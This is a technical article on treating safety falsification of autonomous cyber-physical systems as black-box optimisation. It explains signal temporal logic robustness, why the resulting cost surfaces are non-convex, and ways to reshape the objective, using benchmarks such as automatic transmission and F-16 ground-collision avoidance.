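# Searching for safety failures as black-box optimisation: why the search is non-convex and which global optimisers suit it

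## Setting up the search: disturbances, simulator and the number to minimise

Safety validation tests whether an autonomous system, such as a driverless car or an aircraft's collision-avoidance controller, behaves safely where it will operate. Engineers do much of this testing in simulation, because testing an unfinished system on real roads or in real airspace can be dangerous. They expose the simulated system to sensor errors, awkward traffic or bad weather and look for a run in which it breaks a stated safety requirement. This search is called falsification. If engineers can run the system but cannot usefully analyse its internal workings, they can treat falsification as black-box optimisation. A search program proposes an input, the simulator runs it, and a number computed from the run measures how close the system came to failure. The program then proposes new inputs to try to lower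 that number.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, described the methods for doing this in one notation. Cyber-physical systems are systems whose software and physical machinery interact over time, such as robots, cars, aircraft and planetary rovers.

### System, environment and disturbances

The system under test is the controller, vehicle or other autonomous system being tested for safety. Its environment is everything it interacts with, such as the road and the other cars on it. The tester varies only the disturbances. The Stanford AI Lab gives sensor noise, the behaviour of other agents and the weather as examples. The JuliaCon talk *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses two aircraft on a collision course, with errors in the controller's observations as the disturbances. A series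 of unlucky errors can mislead the controller into decisions that end in a collision.

A disturbance can be an ordinary input rather than a mishap. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark problems of a yearly competition for falsification tools, and in several of them the tester controls a car's throttle and brake. In the F-16 benchmark, the tester chooses only the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, with no input that varies over time, and the test is whether the ground-collision avoidance system keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground for 15 seconds.

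Usually, though, the tester has to choose a whole sequence, because failures tend to build up over several moments. A disturbance trajectory $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ lists what the tester does at each time step. The simulator turns it into a state trajectory $s = (s_1, \dots, s_T)$, which records positions, speeds and whatever else describes the scene:

$$s = f(x)$$

The function $f$ covers the controller, the physics and all the other agents. Treating them as a function assumes that the same $x$ always produces the same $s$. A simulator that draws its own random numbers violates this assumption unless the tester controls the random seed or counts the random draws among the disturbances. The Stanford AI Lab describes a test of an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which the testers could not access the simulator's state and could influence the run only through the seed. An organisation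 may prefer this arrangement if it does not want to expose how its product works.

Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A white box has an analytical description or a model in a formal language. A system can be a black box even to people with full access to it. For example, the developers of a large neural network have all its weights but may be unable to work out from them when it will fail, so they also have to run it and observe its behaviour.

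Under the black-box assumption, a search program has no derivatives to show how the result would change if $x$ changed slightly, and it must run a simulation for every piece of information it gets. Khandait and colleagues mention models that take hours to run once, and *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* describes the goal of falsification methods as minimising the simulation effort needed to find a failure.

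A proof of safety would cover every disturbance trajectory, but it is often out of reach. Formal verification, the field that produces such proofs, has to consider every possible execution, and Corso and colleagues note that it often struggles with large problems for that reason. Some safety questions are also unsolvable in general. Hybrid automata are a standard mathematical model of digital controllers coupled to physical processes, and the basic question about them is whether they can ever reach a given bad state. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) proved in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* that no algorithm can answer this in general, even for timed automata (finite-state machines with clocks) with just one stopwatch, a clock that can pause. It may still be possible to prove individual systems safe, and the tools for doing so are under active development. *The 7th International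 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares the current tools for neural networks on scalability and speed. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make software proofs much cheaper, since a small proof checker can reject any invalid proof that a language model writes. But a proof about a whole car would still need a mathematical model of the road, the sensors and the other drivers.

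### Any failure, the likeliest failure, the chance of failure

Let $\psi$ stand for the safety requirement, treated as the set of all state trajectories that satisfy it. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Falsification asks for any disturbance trajectory that breaks the requirement:

$$\text{find } x \ \text{ such that } \ f(x) \notin \psi$$

An $x$ of this kind is a counterexample. Most-likely failure analysis adds a probability model $p(x)$ of the disturbances, which engineers build from expert knowledge or from recorded data, and asks for the counterexample with the highest probability under it:

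$$\max_x \ p(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) \notin \psi$$

Failure probability estimation asks how often the system would fail if disturbances arrived according to $p$:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\big]$$

The bracketed indicator equals 1 for a failing run and 0 otherwise, so its average is the failure rate.

Plain falsification can find failures that teach engineers little. For example, a tester with free control of a simulated pedestrian can make almost any car hit the pedestrian by having them leap out a metre in front of the bumper. *Adaptive Stress Testing* presents a framework for finding likely failures, arguing that nobody can eliminate failures completely in applications such as autonomous driving, so it matters which ones are most likely to occur. The results depend on how accurate $p$ is. If it gives too little weight to disturbances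 such as sensor errors that persist for several seconds, the failures they cause will rank too low.

Falsification and most-likely failure analysis are both searches, so optimisers apply to them directly. A successful search produces a concrete trajectory that an engineer can replay and study. Estimating $P_{\text{fail}}$ is a statistical problem that becomes urgent mainly when a search has found nothing.

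### A cost that falls below a threshold

The crudest way to falsify a system is to draw disturbance trajectories at random until one of them fails. A bare pass-or-fail verdict permits nothing better, since until the first failure every run looks the same. Optimisation needs a graded signal. Corso and colleagues define a cost $c(x) = c_{\text{state}}(f(x))$, computed from the state trajectory, with a safety threshold $\epsilon$ such that

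$$c(x) \ge \epsilon \quad \text{exactly when} \quad f(x) \in \psi$$

Any $x$ with $c(x) < \epsilon$ is therefore a counterexample, and a search that minimises $c$ is heading for one.

For collisions, the cost is usually the miss distance, the separation of two vehicles or aircraft at their closest approach. Suppose two cars touch when their centres are 2 metres apart. The tester can use the smallest distance between centres as the cost and set $\epsilon = 2$, or subtract 2 from that distance and set $\epsilon = 0$. Because the tester is minimising the cost, a run where the cars miss by half a metre scores better than one where they miss by ten metres, although both are passes.

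Many requirements are more complicated than "do not collide" because they combine several conditions and attach time limits to them. Engineers often write these requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for properties of real-valued signals over time. The simplest STL formula is a comparison of the form $h(s(t)) \ge 0$. Larger formulas combine such comparisons using "not", "and" and "or", and operators such as "always during this interval" and "eventually during this interval".

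Each STL formula comes with a recipe for a number called its robustness, written $\rho$. The number is positive when the run satisfies the formula and negative when the run breaks it, and its size is the margin. The recipe works from the inside of the formula outwards:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| $h(s(t)) \ge 0$ | $h(s(t))$ |
| not $\varphi$ | $-\rho(\varphi)$ |
| $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ | the smaller of $\rho(\varphi_1)$ and $\rho(\varphi_2)$ |
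| $\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$ | the larger of $\rho(\varphi_1)$ and $\rho(\varphi_2)$ |
| always $\varphi$ during $[a,b]$ | the minimum of $\rho(\varphi)$ over times in $[a,b]$ |
| eventually $\varphi$ during $[a,b]$ | the maximum of $\rho(\varphi)$ over times in $[a,b]$ |

The table uses the minimum for a conjunction because both parts must hold. "Always" is a conjunction over every moment in the interval, so its robustness is the minimum over that interval. "Eventually" requires the condition to hold at only one moment, so its robustness is the maximum. In continuous time, the exact definitions use the infimum and supremum instead, because a signal can approach a bound without reaching it. STL also has an "until" operator, whose robustness nests minima inside a maximum.

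Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation. Two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. Write $d_h$ and $d_v$ for the two separations. The forbidden condition "$d_h < 500$ and $d_v < 100$" has robustness $\min(500 - d_h,\ 100 - d_v)$. Negating it flips the signs and turns the minimum into a maximum, and "always" adds a minimum over time:

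$$\rho = \min_t \ \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\ d_v(t) - 100\big)$$

When the aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically, the inner maximum is $\max(-50, 200) = 200$, which satisfies the requirement by a wide margin. If the vertical separation is only 80 feet, the maximum is $\max(-50, -20) = -20$, which violates it. An example of an "eventually" requirement is that a vehicle must come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds. If its closest approach is 7 feet, the robustness is $+3$. If its closest approach is 12 feet, the robustness is $-2$.

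Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, took a signal that satisfies a formula and measured its distance to the nearest signal that does not. They proved that the margin computed by recursive rules like those in the table never exceeds this distance. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, restate the guarantee in terms of the quantities $h$ that the formula compares with zero. If a run has robustness $r$, every other run in which those quantities stay within $|r|$ of their original values at every moment gets the same verdict. For example, an aircraft encounter with $\rho = 200$ would still pass if both separations shrank by 199 feet throughout.

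The guarantee applies only to the simulation's outputs. It doesn't measure how far the tester would have to move the inputs to use up the margin, and an input with small robustness can be far from the nearest counterexample. Robustness of this kind also ignores timing. Donzé and Maler point out that a signal that is positive for most of an interval and one that only spikes briefly just before the deadline can have the same robustness for "eventually positive", although a slight delay would make the second miss the deadline. They define a separate measure of tolerance to time shifts to capture the difference.

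Robustness with $\epsilon = 0$ is the standard objective for STL requirements, but testers don't have to use it alone. Any objective with the right sign gives the right verdict, so objectives differ mainly in how well they guide the search. Khandait and colleagues describe a tool, ATheNA, that averages the robustness with a second score, which an engineer designs by hand for each requirement. This average may guide the search better, but its sign no longer shows whether the requirement is violated, so someone has to check that separately.

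### Making likelihood count

To look for likely failures, a tester has to put $p(x)$ into the cost, and Corso and colleagues describe two ways of doing it. One switches from the safety cost to the probability as soon as a run fails:

$$c'(x) = \begin{cases} c(x) & \text{if } c(x) \ge \epsilon \\ -p(x) & \text{if } c(x) < \epsilon \end{cases}$$

With $\epsilon = 0$, this cost orders trajectories correctly. Every failure with nonzero probability scores below every safe run, and more likely failures score lower. But the cost can be hard to minimise. It doesn't depend on likelihood until the search reaches a failure, and $p(x)$ may be tiny for long trajectories. If each of 100 independent steps has probability one half, the product is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. The differences in cost between failures are then almost zero.

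The other way subtracts a weighted likelihood everywhere:

$$c'(x) = c(x) - \lambda\, p(x), \qquad \lambda > 0$$

This penalised cost steers the search towards plausible disturbances from the start, and Corso and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to optimise. However, the user has to choose the weight $\lambda$. Suppose a safe run has cost 0.5 and probability 0.9, while a failing run has cost $-0.1$ and probability 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the safe run scores $-0.4$ and the failing run $-0.2$, so minimising the score favours the safe run. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores are $0.05$ and $-0.15$, so it favours the failing run, as intended. Since a safe run can have a negative penalised cost, the program must also track $c(x)$ itself to identify failures.

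Adaptive stress testing avoids multiplying probabilities into tiny products by adding the logarithms of the probabilities at each time step. It also penalises runs that end without a failure. Testers can add other terms for realism. For example, Corso and colleagues cite work on driving scenarios that penalises disturbances in which the other cars ignore traffic law.

### From a continuous signal to ten numbers

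A driver's throttle input varies continuously over time, and no optimiser can search over all possible curves. The standard remedy is to choose a few times, called control points, and let the search set the input's value only at those. A fixed rule fills in the rest, and may hold each value constant until the next control point, join the values with straight lines or draw a smooth curve through them. A disturbance trajectory is then a finite list of numbers, each with a lower and an upper limit.

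The competition that Khandait and colleagues report on runs in two versions for this reason. In one, each team chooses its own control points and interpolation, provided the choice is reasonable and does not use knowledge of the answer. In the other, the organisers prescribe the form of the signal. In the automatic-transmission benchmark, for example, the inputs may jump at most once every five time units. In both versions, the form of the signal determines which counterexamples the search can find. If a system fails only when the driver brakes sharply for half a second, a search with control points five seconds apart will never find the failure. More control points would allow such inputs but would also enlarge the space to explore.

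The automatic-transmission benchmark makes a good worked example, and Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, go through it in detail. The system under test is a simulated car whose controller selects one of four gears. The inputs are the throttle, between 0 and 100, and the brake, between 0 and 325, and the car starts at rest. The simulation lasts 50 seconds and returns the car's speed $v$, the engine speed and the gear. The requirement known as AT1 is that the car's speed stay at or below 120 throughout the first 20 seconds. By the rule for "always", its robustness is

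$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 20} \big(120 - v(t)\big) = 120 - \max_{0 \le t \le 20} v(t)$$

or in words, the gap between the limit and the highest speed in the window.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use 7 control points for the throttle and 3 for the brake, evenly spaced over the 50 seconds, with a smooth curve between them. A candidate input is a list of 10 numbers, so falsifying AT1 is a search in a ten-dimensional box. They compare two points in that box. The first sets the throttle to 100 at its first three control points and to 0 at the other four, and keeps the brake at 0. The car peaks at about 119.6 inside the window, so the robustness is $+0.42$. This is a near miss, because the speed passes 120 shortly after the 20 seconds are up. The second sets the throttle to 100 at all seven control points. The speed reaches about 120.2 at 20 seconds and the robustness is $-0.21$, so this input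 is a counterexample.

The spacing of the control points explains the difference. The throttle's third control point falls at about 16.7 seconds and its fourth at 25. The two inputs are identical up to the third point, but in the near miss the throttle then eases off towards zero during the last 3.3 seconds of the 20-second window, which lowers the car's speed by about 0.6. The fourth point matters even though it lies outside the window, because the curve is interpolated towards it. The last two points, at about 41.7 and 50 seconds, have no effect within the window, so changing them leaves the robustness the same and simulations that vary only those points are wasted.

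AT1 looks trivial to a person who knows which inputs control the throttle, but it is hard for a program that has only ten unnamed numbers and one score to work with. Even full throttle with no braking breaks the limit by only 0.21, which suggests that the failing inputs occupy a small corner of the box. Khandait and colleagues report that uniform random sampling found no failing input in any of ten runs of 1,500 simulations each.

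### The shape of the cost

How hard it is to minimise a cost depends on its shape. The easy case is a convex function. A function $c$ is convex if, for any two points $x$ and $y$ and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$c\big(\alpha x + (1-\alpha) y\big) \le \alpha\, c(x) + (1-\alpha)\, c(y)$$

A straight line between any two points on the graph of a convex function never passes below the graph. A bowl has this shape. Walking downhill from anywhere in a bowl until no nearby point is lower leads to the bottom, because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum.

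A non-convex cost with a single input from 0 to 10 might start at 5, fall in a straight line to 2 at input 2, climb to 6 at input 5, drop to $-1$ at input 7, rise to 4 at input 8 and stay at 4 up to input 10. The line joining the low points at inputs 2 and 7 passes through 0.2 at input 5, below the curve's value of 6, so the curve fails the test for convexity.

A local minimum is a point whose cost is no higher than that of any nearby point, though lower costs may exist elsewhere. The valley floors at inputs 2 and 7 are both local minima. The basin of a local minimum is the set of starting points from which descent ends there. The ridge at input 5 separates the two basins, so a search that starts at 4 and only moves downhill ends at input 2, with a cost of 2, without revealing that the system can fail. The flat stretch from 8 to 10 is a plateau, a region where the cost does not change. A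 search that starts at 9 and checks only its immediate neighbours therefore has no basis for choosing left over right.

Objective functions for real autonomous systems tend to have many local minima, partly because of the min and max operations in the robustness formula and partly because of the systems themselves. They also can't be plotted in full. With ten inputs, the function is defined over a ten-dimensional box, and a tester knows its value only at the points already simulated.

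Falsification is easier than ordinary minimisation in one respect, because any cost below zero is enough. In the picture, every input between roughly 6.7 and 7.2 is a counterexample, so a search that lands on 6.8 can stop there without reaching the bottom of the valley at 7. A local minimum is a trap only if its cost is zero or higher. Most-likely failure analysis lacks this advantage, because the search must continue past the first counterexample and compare failures with one another.

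## Why the cost surface has many local minima

Local minima can come from the robustness formula or from the system under test. The source matters because an engineer can rewrite a formula but usually has to test the system as it stands.

### The requirement itself

The cost surface can have many local minima even in the easiest case, where the dynamics are linear. Each position is then a weighted sum of the disturbances plus a constant, and the distance from a vehicle to an obstacle at any single moment is a convex function of the disturbances. But the cost for a requirement to "always" keep clear of the obstacle is the minimum of these distances over time. A minimum of convex functions is generally not convex, and each moment can contribute its own local minimum.

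An invented example with one input shows the effect. Let $x$, between $-3$ and $3$, be a vehicle's sideways speed, so that the vehicle has moved sideways by $x$ after one second and by $2x$ after two. A moving obstacle is at $-1$ at the first moment and at $3$ at the second. The cost is the smaller of the two margins:

$$c(x) = \min\big(|x+1| + 0.3,\ |2x-3| - 0.2\big)$$

With these constants, the obstacle is slightly too far ahead to touch the vehicle at the first moment but close enough to hit it at the second. The first margin is lowest at $x=-1$, a near miss of 0.3, and the second is lowest at $x=1.5$, a failure of $-0.2$. The ridge between the basins is at $x=0.5$, where the two margins are equal and the cost is 1.8. Descent from anywhere left of the ridge ends at the near miss. That stretch covers 3.5 of the 6 units, so 58% of uniformly chosen starting points reveal no failure. Each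 margin alone is a V with one lowest point, and the cost has two basins because it takes the smaller margin at each $x$.

The maximum of convex functions is also convex, because a straight line that lies on or above every function also lies on or above their maximum. Some requirements therefore do not create multiple local minima. For example, if a car must exceed a speed of 50 at some moment in the first 20 seconds, the robustness is the largest value of $v(t)-50$ in that window. With linear dynamics, this is a convex function of the inputs, so the search for inputs that keep the car slow has a single basin.

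*STLCCP* (2023) relates logical operators to curvature for the opposite problem, in which a planner looks for a trajectory that satisfies an STL formula. It reverses the sign of robustness, so "and" and "always" become maxima and give convex constraints, while "or" and "eventually" become minima and give concave ones. A tester looks for a trajectory that violates the formula, so the operators swap roles, and "always", which is easy for the planner, is hard for the tester.

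At each moment, the aircraft-separation requirement takes the larger of a horizontal and a vertical margin, which is convex if the dynamics are linear. The "always" operator then takes the minimum of that value over the whole encounter, which can create many local minima.

A speed limit gives the cost surface a different shape. With linear dynamics, each margin $120 - v(t)$ is a linear function of the inputs, so the minimum over time is concave, like an upside-down bowl. A concave function on a box reaches its lowest value at a corner, but other corners can also be local minima, and with ten inputs the box has 1,024 corners.

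Because the cost takes a minimum over time, it also depends on very little of each run. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compute the "critical time", the moment whose signal values determine the robustness. Small changes to the signals at other times usually leave the robustness unchanged. As the tester varies the input, the critical time can jump, and the cost has a kink wherever this happens. The ridge in the toy example is such a kink, where the critical time switches from the first second to the next.

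### Controllers that react

Most systems under test are nonlinear, and many are built to respond to danger. Suppose a car brakes hard by itself when it predicts a collision within 1.5 seconds, and the tester controls how sharply another car cuts in front of it. As the cut-in gets sharper, the gap between the cars narrows and the cost falls, until the prediction crosses the 1.5-second threshold. The brakes then engage and the gap ends up wider than before, so the cost jumps. Only a much more violent cut-in defeats the brakes and causes a collision, which lowers the cost again. This leaves a local minimum just short of the braking threshold. A search that moves in small steps will stop there, because a slightly sharper cut-in raises the cost.

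Industrial models contain many thresholds like this. *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems* (Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues) lists features common in control designs: logical conditions on the inputs that select an operating mode, switching that depends strongly on the shape of the input signal, and highly nonlinear, occasionally discontinuous physical dynamics. The benchmarks that Khandait and colleagues describe have the same features. In the fuel-control benchmark, the controller switches from normal mode to power mode when the throttle angle rises above 61.2 degrees. The F-16 benchmark has 16 continuous variables and a finite-state machine that switches between the aircraft's automatic manoeuvres.

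Reactive control also means that failing inputs may lie well inside the box instead of at its extremes. For the automatic-transmission requirement AT51, which concerns how long the car stays in first gear, the ATheNA paper concludes from a study of the model that the first three throttle settings should be close to 35%, 0% and 50%, with as much braking as possible. For AT53, the same requirement for third gear, it aims for 100%, 20% and 0% with little braking. A rule such as "more throttle is worse" would not produce either pattern.

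### Small changes early in a long run

A disturbance in the first second can affect everything that follows. If each time step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, an initial deviation of one millimetre grows to almost 14 metres after 100 steps. Growth alone makes the cost surface steep without adding basins, since a linear system that amplifies deviations is still linear. Many basins appear when the system also folds, repeatedly bringing widely separated states back together.

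The logistic map, a textbook example of chaos, shows this with a single number:

$$s_{t+1} = 4 s_t (1 - s_t)$$

Suppose the tester chooses the starting value $s_0$ between 0 and 1. The state after one step, plotted against $s_0$, is a single hump. The state after two steps has two humps, because the map stretches the interval to twice its length and folds it over. Each further step doubles the number of humps, so after ten steps there are 512, with 511 valleys between them. In this map all the valleys are equally deep. If the cost also included a gentle slope, one valley would be the lowest, and descent from most starting points would end in one of the others.

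Few engineered systems are highly sensitive to early disturbances, because a good controller shrinks deviations. A car with a working lane-keeping system recovers from an early gust of wind, and ten seconds later the gust makes almost no difference. Sensitivity is more of a problem when a small early disturbance determines a discrete outcome, such as whether another driver merges in front of the test car or behind it. Two almost identical disturbance trajectories then lead to different traffic situations, each with its own closest approach.

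### Separate ways of failing

A car that meets an obstacle can swerve left into oncoming traffic or right into the kerb. Different disturbances cause the two accidents, and one halfway between those disturbances may cause neither accident.

This can happen even with very simple dynamics. Ernst and Fejlek (2024), in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, use a system whose output $y$ starts at 0 and rises or falls at a rate that the tester sets between $-1$ and $1$ for 30 seconds. The requirement is that if $y$ ever exceeds 6, it must never drop to $-6$. The system can fail by going up first and then down, or down first and then up. By the robustness rules,

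$$\rho = \max\big(6 - \max_t y(t),\ 6 + \min_t y(t)\big)$$

Suppose the tester sets the rate to $+1$ for 10 seconds and then to $-1$ for 20. The output climbs to 10 and then falls to $-10$, so the robustness is $-4$. The mirror image of this input also scores $-4$. The average of the two inputs is a rate of zero throughout, which keeps $y$ at 0 and scores $+6$. A convex cost could not exceed $-4$ at that midpoint, so this cost is not convex.

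A requirement with several parts joined by "and" can also be violated in several ways, since breaking any one part is enough. In a benchmark with five cars in a line, the requirement CCx is that each of the four gaps between neighbouring cars stays above 7.5 for 50 seconds. Its robustness is the minimum over the four gaps and every moment in the window. A search can use its whole budget narrowing the gap between the first two cars when the gap between the last two would have been easier to reduce to 7.5.

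### Learned components

A neural network can add bumps of its own. Many networks are made of units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Two such units are enough to build a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

$$T(x) = 2\max(x, 0) - 4\max(x - \tfrac{1}{2},\, 0), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1$$

If the output of one tent is the input of the next, the number of peaks doubles with each layer, as it does with each time step of the logistic map. Ten layers, with 20 units in all, give 512 peaks. Training does not normally produce such a sawtooth, but the example shows how irregular a small network's output can be. A learned image classifier can also switch abruptly between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" when the picture changes slightly, and a controller that relies on it will then switch its behaviour too.

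Judging by the competition's results, a neural network does not seem to make a search hard by itself. Two of the benchmarks have neural network controllers, one of which moves a levitating magnet to a requested position. When tools could choose the form of the input, uniform random sampling found a violation of the magnet benchmark's main requirement in all ten runs, after 39 simulations on average. The other controller regulates the pressure in a steam condenser, and random sampling never found a failure there. The two benchmarks differ in physics, requirements and input ranges, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the network.

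### Plateaus and jumps

Some signals, such as the selected gear or a warning light, take only a few values. Robustness computed from them also takes only a few values, because a minimum or maximum is always one of the numbers it is taken over.

The gear requirements AT51 to AT54 illustrate this. Under AT51, a car that shifts into first gear must stay there for at least 2.5 seconds, and the other three set the same rule for second, third and fourth gear. Suppose a tool treats "in first gear" as the comparison "gear number below 1.5". The margin is then $0.5$ in first gear, $-0.5$ in second and $-1.5$ in third. A run that holds first gear for 20 seconds and a run that holds it for 2.6 seconds both score $+0.5$, although the second is very close to a violation. If the tester shortens the hold to 2.4 seconds, the score drops at once to $-0.5$. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues observed plateaus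 of this kind at levels such as 0.5. Their language-model search never found a violation of AT51, and it found one of AT54 in only one run, with one of the three models they tried.

Ernst and Fejlek tried CMA-ES on a requirement that combines the car's speed and gear at different times. CMA-ES is a widely used optimiser that samples a cloud of points and moves the cloud towards the better ones. It almost always stopped immediately because every nearby sample had the same robustness. Deshmukh and colleagues describe surfaces with plateaus and "narrow valleys" in models whose outputs are true-or-false signals or depend closely on internal true-or-false conditions. The cost is much lower inside a valley, but nothing outside it indicates where it is.

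Jumps also cause problems for methods that fit a smooth curve to past results, because the curve will be wrong on both sides of the jump. Part-X, a method in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, addresses this by dividing the input space into regions and fitting a separate model in each. Khandait and colleagues note that it only needs to assume that robustness is locally continuous.

### When one signal hides another

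Robustness calculations compare margins without regard to their units. An engine speed in revolutions per minute (rpm) has margins in the hundreds or thousands, while a car's speed has margins in the tens. Researchers call the resulting difficulty the scale problem.

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, explain it with the requirement that whenever the engine runs above 4,000 rpm, the car must be going faster than 20 km/h. The requirement holds at any moment when the engine speed is at most 4,000 or the car's speed is above 20, so its robustness is

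$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 30} \ \max\big(4000 - \text{rpm}(t),\ \text{speed}(t) - 20\big)$$

Suppose the engine is at 3,900 rpm and the car at 60 km/h. The margins are 100 and 40, so the maximum is 100. If the car slows to 30 km/h, it gets closer to a violation, but the maximum is still 100. In revolutions per hour, the engine's margin is 6,000, which exceeds the car's by even more. In revolutions per second, it is about 1.7, so the maximum is now the car's margin, and small changes in engine speed don't affect it. Changing the units alters the surface that the optimiser has to search, even though the physical situation is the same.

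Zhang and colleagues say that most specifications in industry have the form "if this event occurs, that countermeasure must follow", which is logically an "or" because it holds when either the event does not occur or the countermeasure follows.

"And" has the opposite bias, because it keeps the smaller margin. Ernst and Fejlek tested a requirement that the engine must not reach 4,770 rpm and then drop to 1,000 rpm within the next second. They ran CMA-ES from 50 random inputs, with a limit of 2,500 simulations per run, and 12 runs found a failure. When they used "and" to add a condition on the car's speed, none of the 50 runs found a failure, although the same counterexample still broke the combined requirement. The speed condition usually had the smaller margin, so the search mostly followed that condition and got little information about the engine.

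### Repairing the objective

The simplest fix is to divide each signal by its range, so that all margins are similar in size. Corso and colleagues point out that testers may not know the ranges in advance. Even with equal ranges, the signals may not be equally important, since a signal may use only a small part of its range near a failure.

Corso and colleagues also describe minimising $-e^{-\rho}$ in place of $\rho$, which keeps the value of very safe runs from rising above zero. However, the transformation preserves the order of the scores, so every local minimum stays where it was. It also makes safe regions nearly flat. A robustness of 10 becomes about $-0.00005$ and a robustness of 20 about $-0.000000002$, which leaves little difference for the search to follow.

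**Smooth approximations** replace the minimum with a formula that has no kinks. A common choice for numbers $z_1, \dots, z_n$ is

$$\text{softmin}(z) = -\frac{1}{k} \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-k z_i}$$

A large $k$ keeps the softmin close to the true minimum, and a small $k$ blends all the numbers together. In the toy example with $k=1$, both basins remain. With $k=0.1$ they merge into one, and descent from anywhere leads to the failure at $x=1.5$. If both V's had the same slope, a plain average of them would be flat between the two low points and would favour neither. At $k=0.1$, however, the smoothed cost is about $-4.6$ at the harmless near miss and $-5.7$ at the failure, so its sign no longer separates safe runs from failures. Even mild smoothing can affect the verdict, because the softmin can be lower than the true minimum by as much as $(\log n)/k$, which is 0.76 for 2,000 time samples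 and $k=10$. That is more than the margin of 0.42 in the AT1 near miss, so a tool that uses smoothing must still check each promising run with the exact formula.

**Averages over time** help with requirements about timing, which standard robustness ignores. Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, give the example of an airbag that must operate within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. Their averaged "eventually" gives a higher score the earlier the event happens, so a search for failures can lower the score by delaying the airbag. Their averaged "always" can express that a gear should stay engaged for a minimum time and preferably longer, which gives a slope where AT51 has a plateau. In their experiments, some searches became several times faster, and some found failures where searches using the original formula had found none.

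Averaging can hide a failure. If a margin is $+2$ for half of an interval and $-1$ for the other half, its average is $+0.5$, even though the condition failed half the time. Akazaki and Hasuo therefore keep separate positive and negative scores so that the two cannot cancel. They also note that more expressive logics generally take more computation to evaluate, although under mild assumptions their algorithm's running time grows only linearly with the signal's length. An engineer also has to decide which parts of each requirement to average.

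**Adding contributions** is another alternative to keeping only the smallest or largest margin. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Lidén Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) compared an additive definition with the standard one on several benchmark models. Which worked better depended on both the model and the requirement, so a tester may have to try both. Zhang and colleagues note that addition and multiplication do not avoid the scale problem, and they doubt that any fixed pair of arithmetic operations for "and" and "or" can.

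Sometimes rewriting the formula is enough. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues show that two logically equivalent ways to express a rule that switches between two conditions can have different robustness. Take a speed limit of 50 km/h in third gear or lower and 200 km/h in higher gears. One version is "the gear is low and the speed is under 50, or the gear is high and the speed is under 200". The other is "if the gear is low, the speed is under 50, and if the gear is high, the speed is under 200". Suppose the car is in second gear at 40 km/h. The margins are 1 for the gear, 10 for the lower limit and 160 for the higher one, so the first version has robustness 1 and the second has robustness 10. If the car speeds up to 45 km/h, the first version still gives 1, but the second falls to 5, which guides the search towards the limit. Rewriting needs no extra simulations, but someone has to notice that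 the original wording hides the useful signal.

Working on one part of a requirement at a time avoids comparing the signals. Zhang and colleagues use a bandit algorithm, a rule for dividing trials among options with unknown rewards, to choose which half of a requirement to try to violate next. The reward is the fraction by which the search has reduced that half's robustness so far, so units cancel out. When the halves are joined by "or", both must fail at the same moment, and the method measures one half only at the moments when the other has already failed. In their experiments, changing the units made almost no difference to the results. The method handles only requirements with two parts inside an "always", and the search on each half uses only that half's simulations. Each half must also be fairly easy to violate separately, since otherwise there may be no moments at which to measure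 the other.

ForeSee extends the idea to larger formulas. Its measure, QB-Robustness, combines a quantitative score with true-or-false checks. At each "and" or "or", the tool selects one part to score numerically and only checks whether the others hold. If the requirement is "A and B" and the tool selects A, a run that breaks B is a counterexample, and any other run is scored by A's margin. The tool never compares the margins of A and B, so neither can mask the other. Some parts guide the search better than others, so ForeSee chooses between them with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries different paths through the formula and returns more often to those that have done well. Some simulations are spent on unhelpful paths because the right one isn't known in advance.

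**Hand-made fitness functions** use an engineer's knowledge of the system. ATheNA derived its functions by reverse-engineering the models, and for AT51 and AT54 it gave ordinary robustness a weight of zero. The cost for AT51 then measures only how far the throttle and brake settings are from a pattern the engineers had already worked out. This avoids the plateau, but the engineers have done much of the search themselves and must repeat that work for the next system. A wrong guess about the pattern would lead the optimiser away from the failure.

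All the other repairs change how a tool scores a run after the simulation. They can remove basins, plateaus and masking that come from the scoring formula. They don't change how the system responds to a disturbance, so the emergency brake still engages at its threshold, small early changes still grow, the simple integrator can still fail in two opposite ways, and a learned controller's response is still bumpy.

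### Why many of these searches are still easy

Random sampling often finds failures within a few dozen simulations despite these sources of local minima. Non-convexity means only that descent can get stuck in a local minimum, and in several common situations it has little effect on the search.

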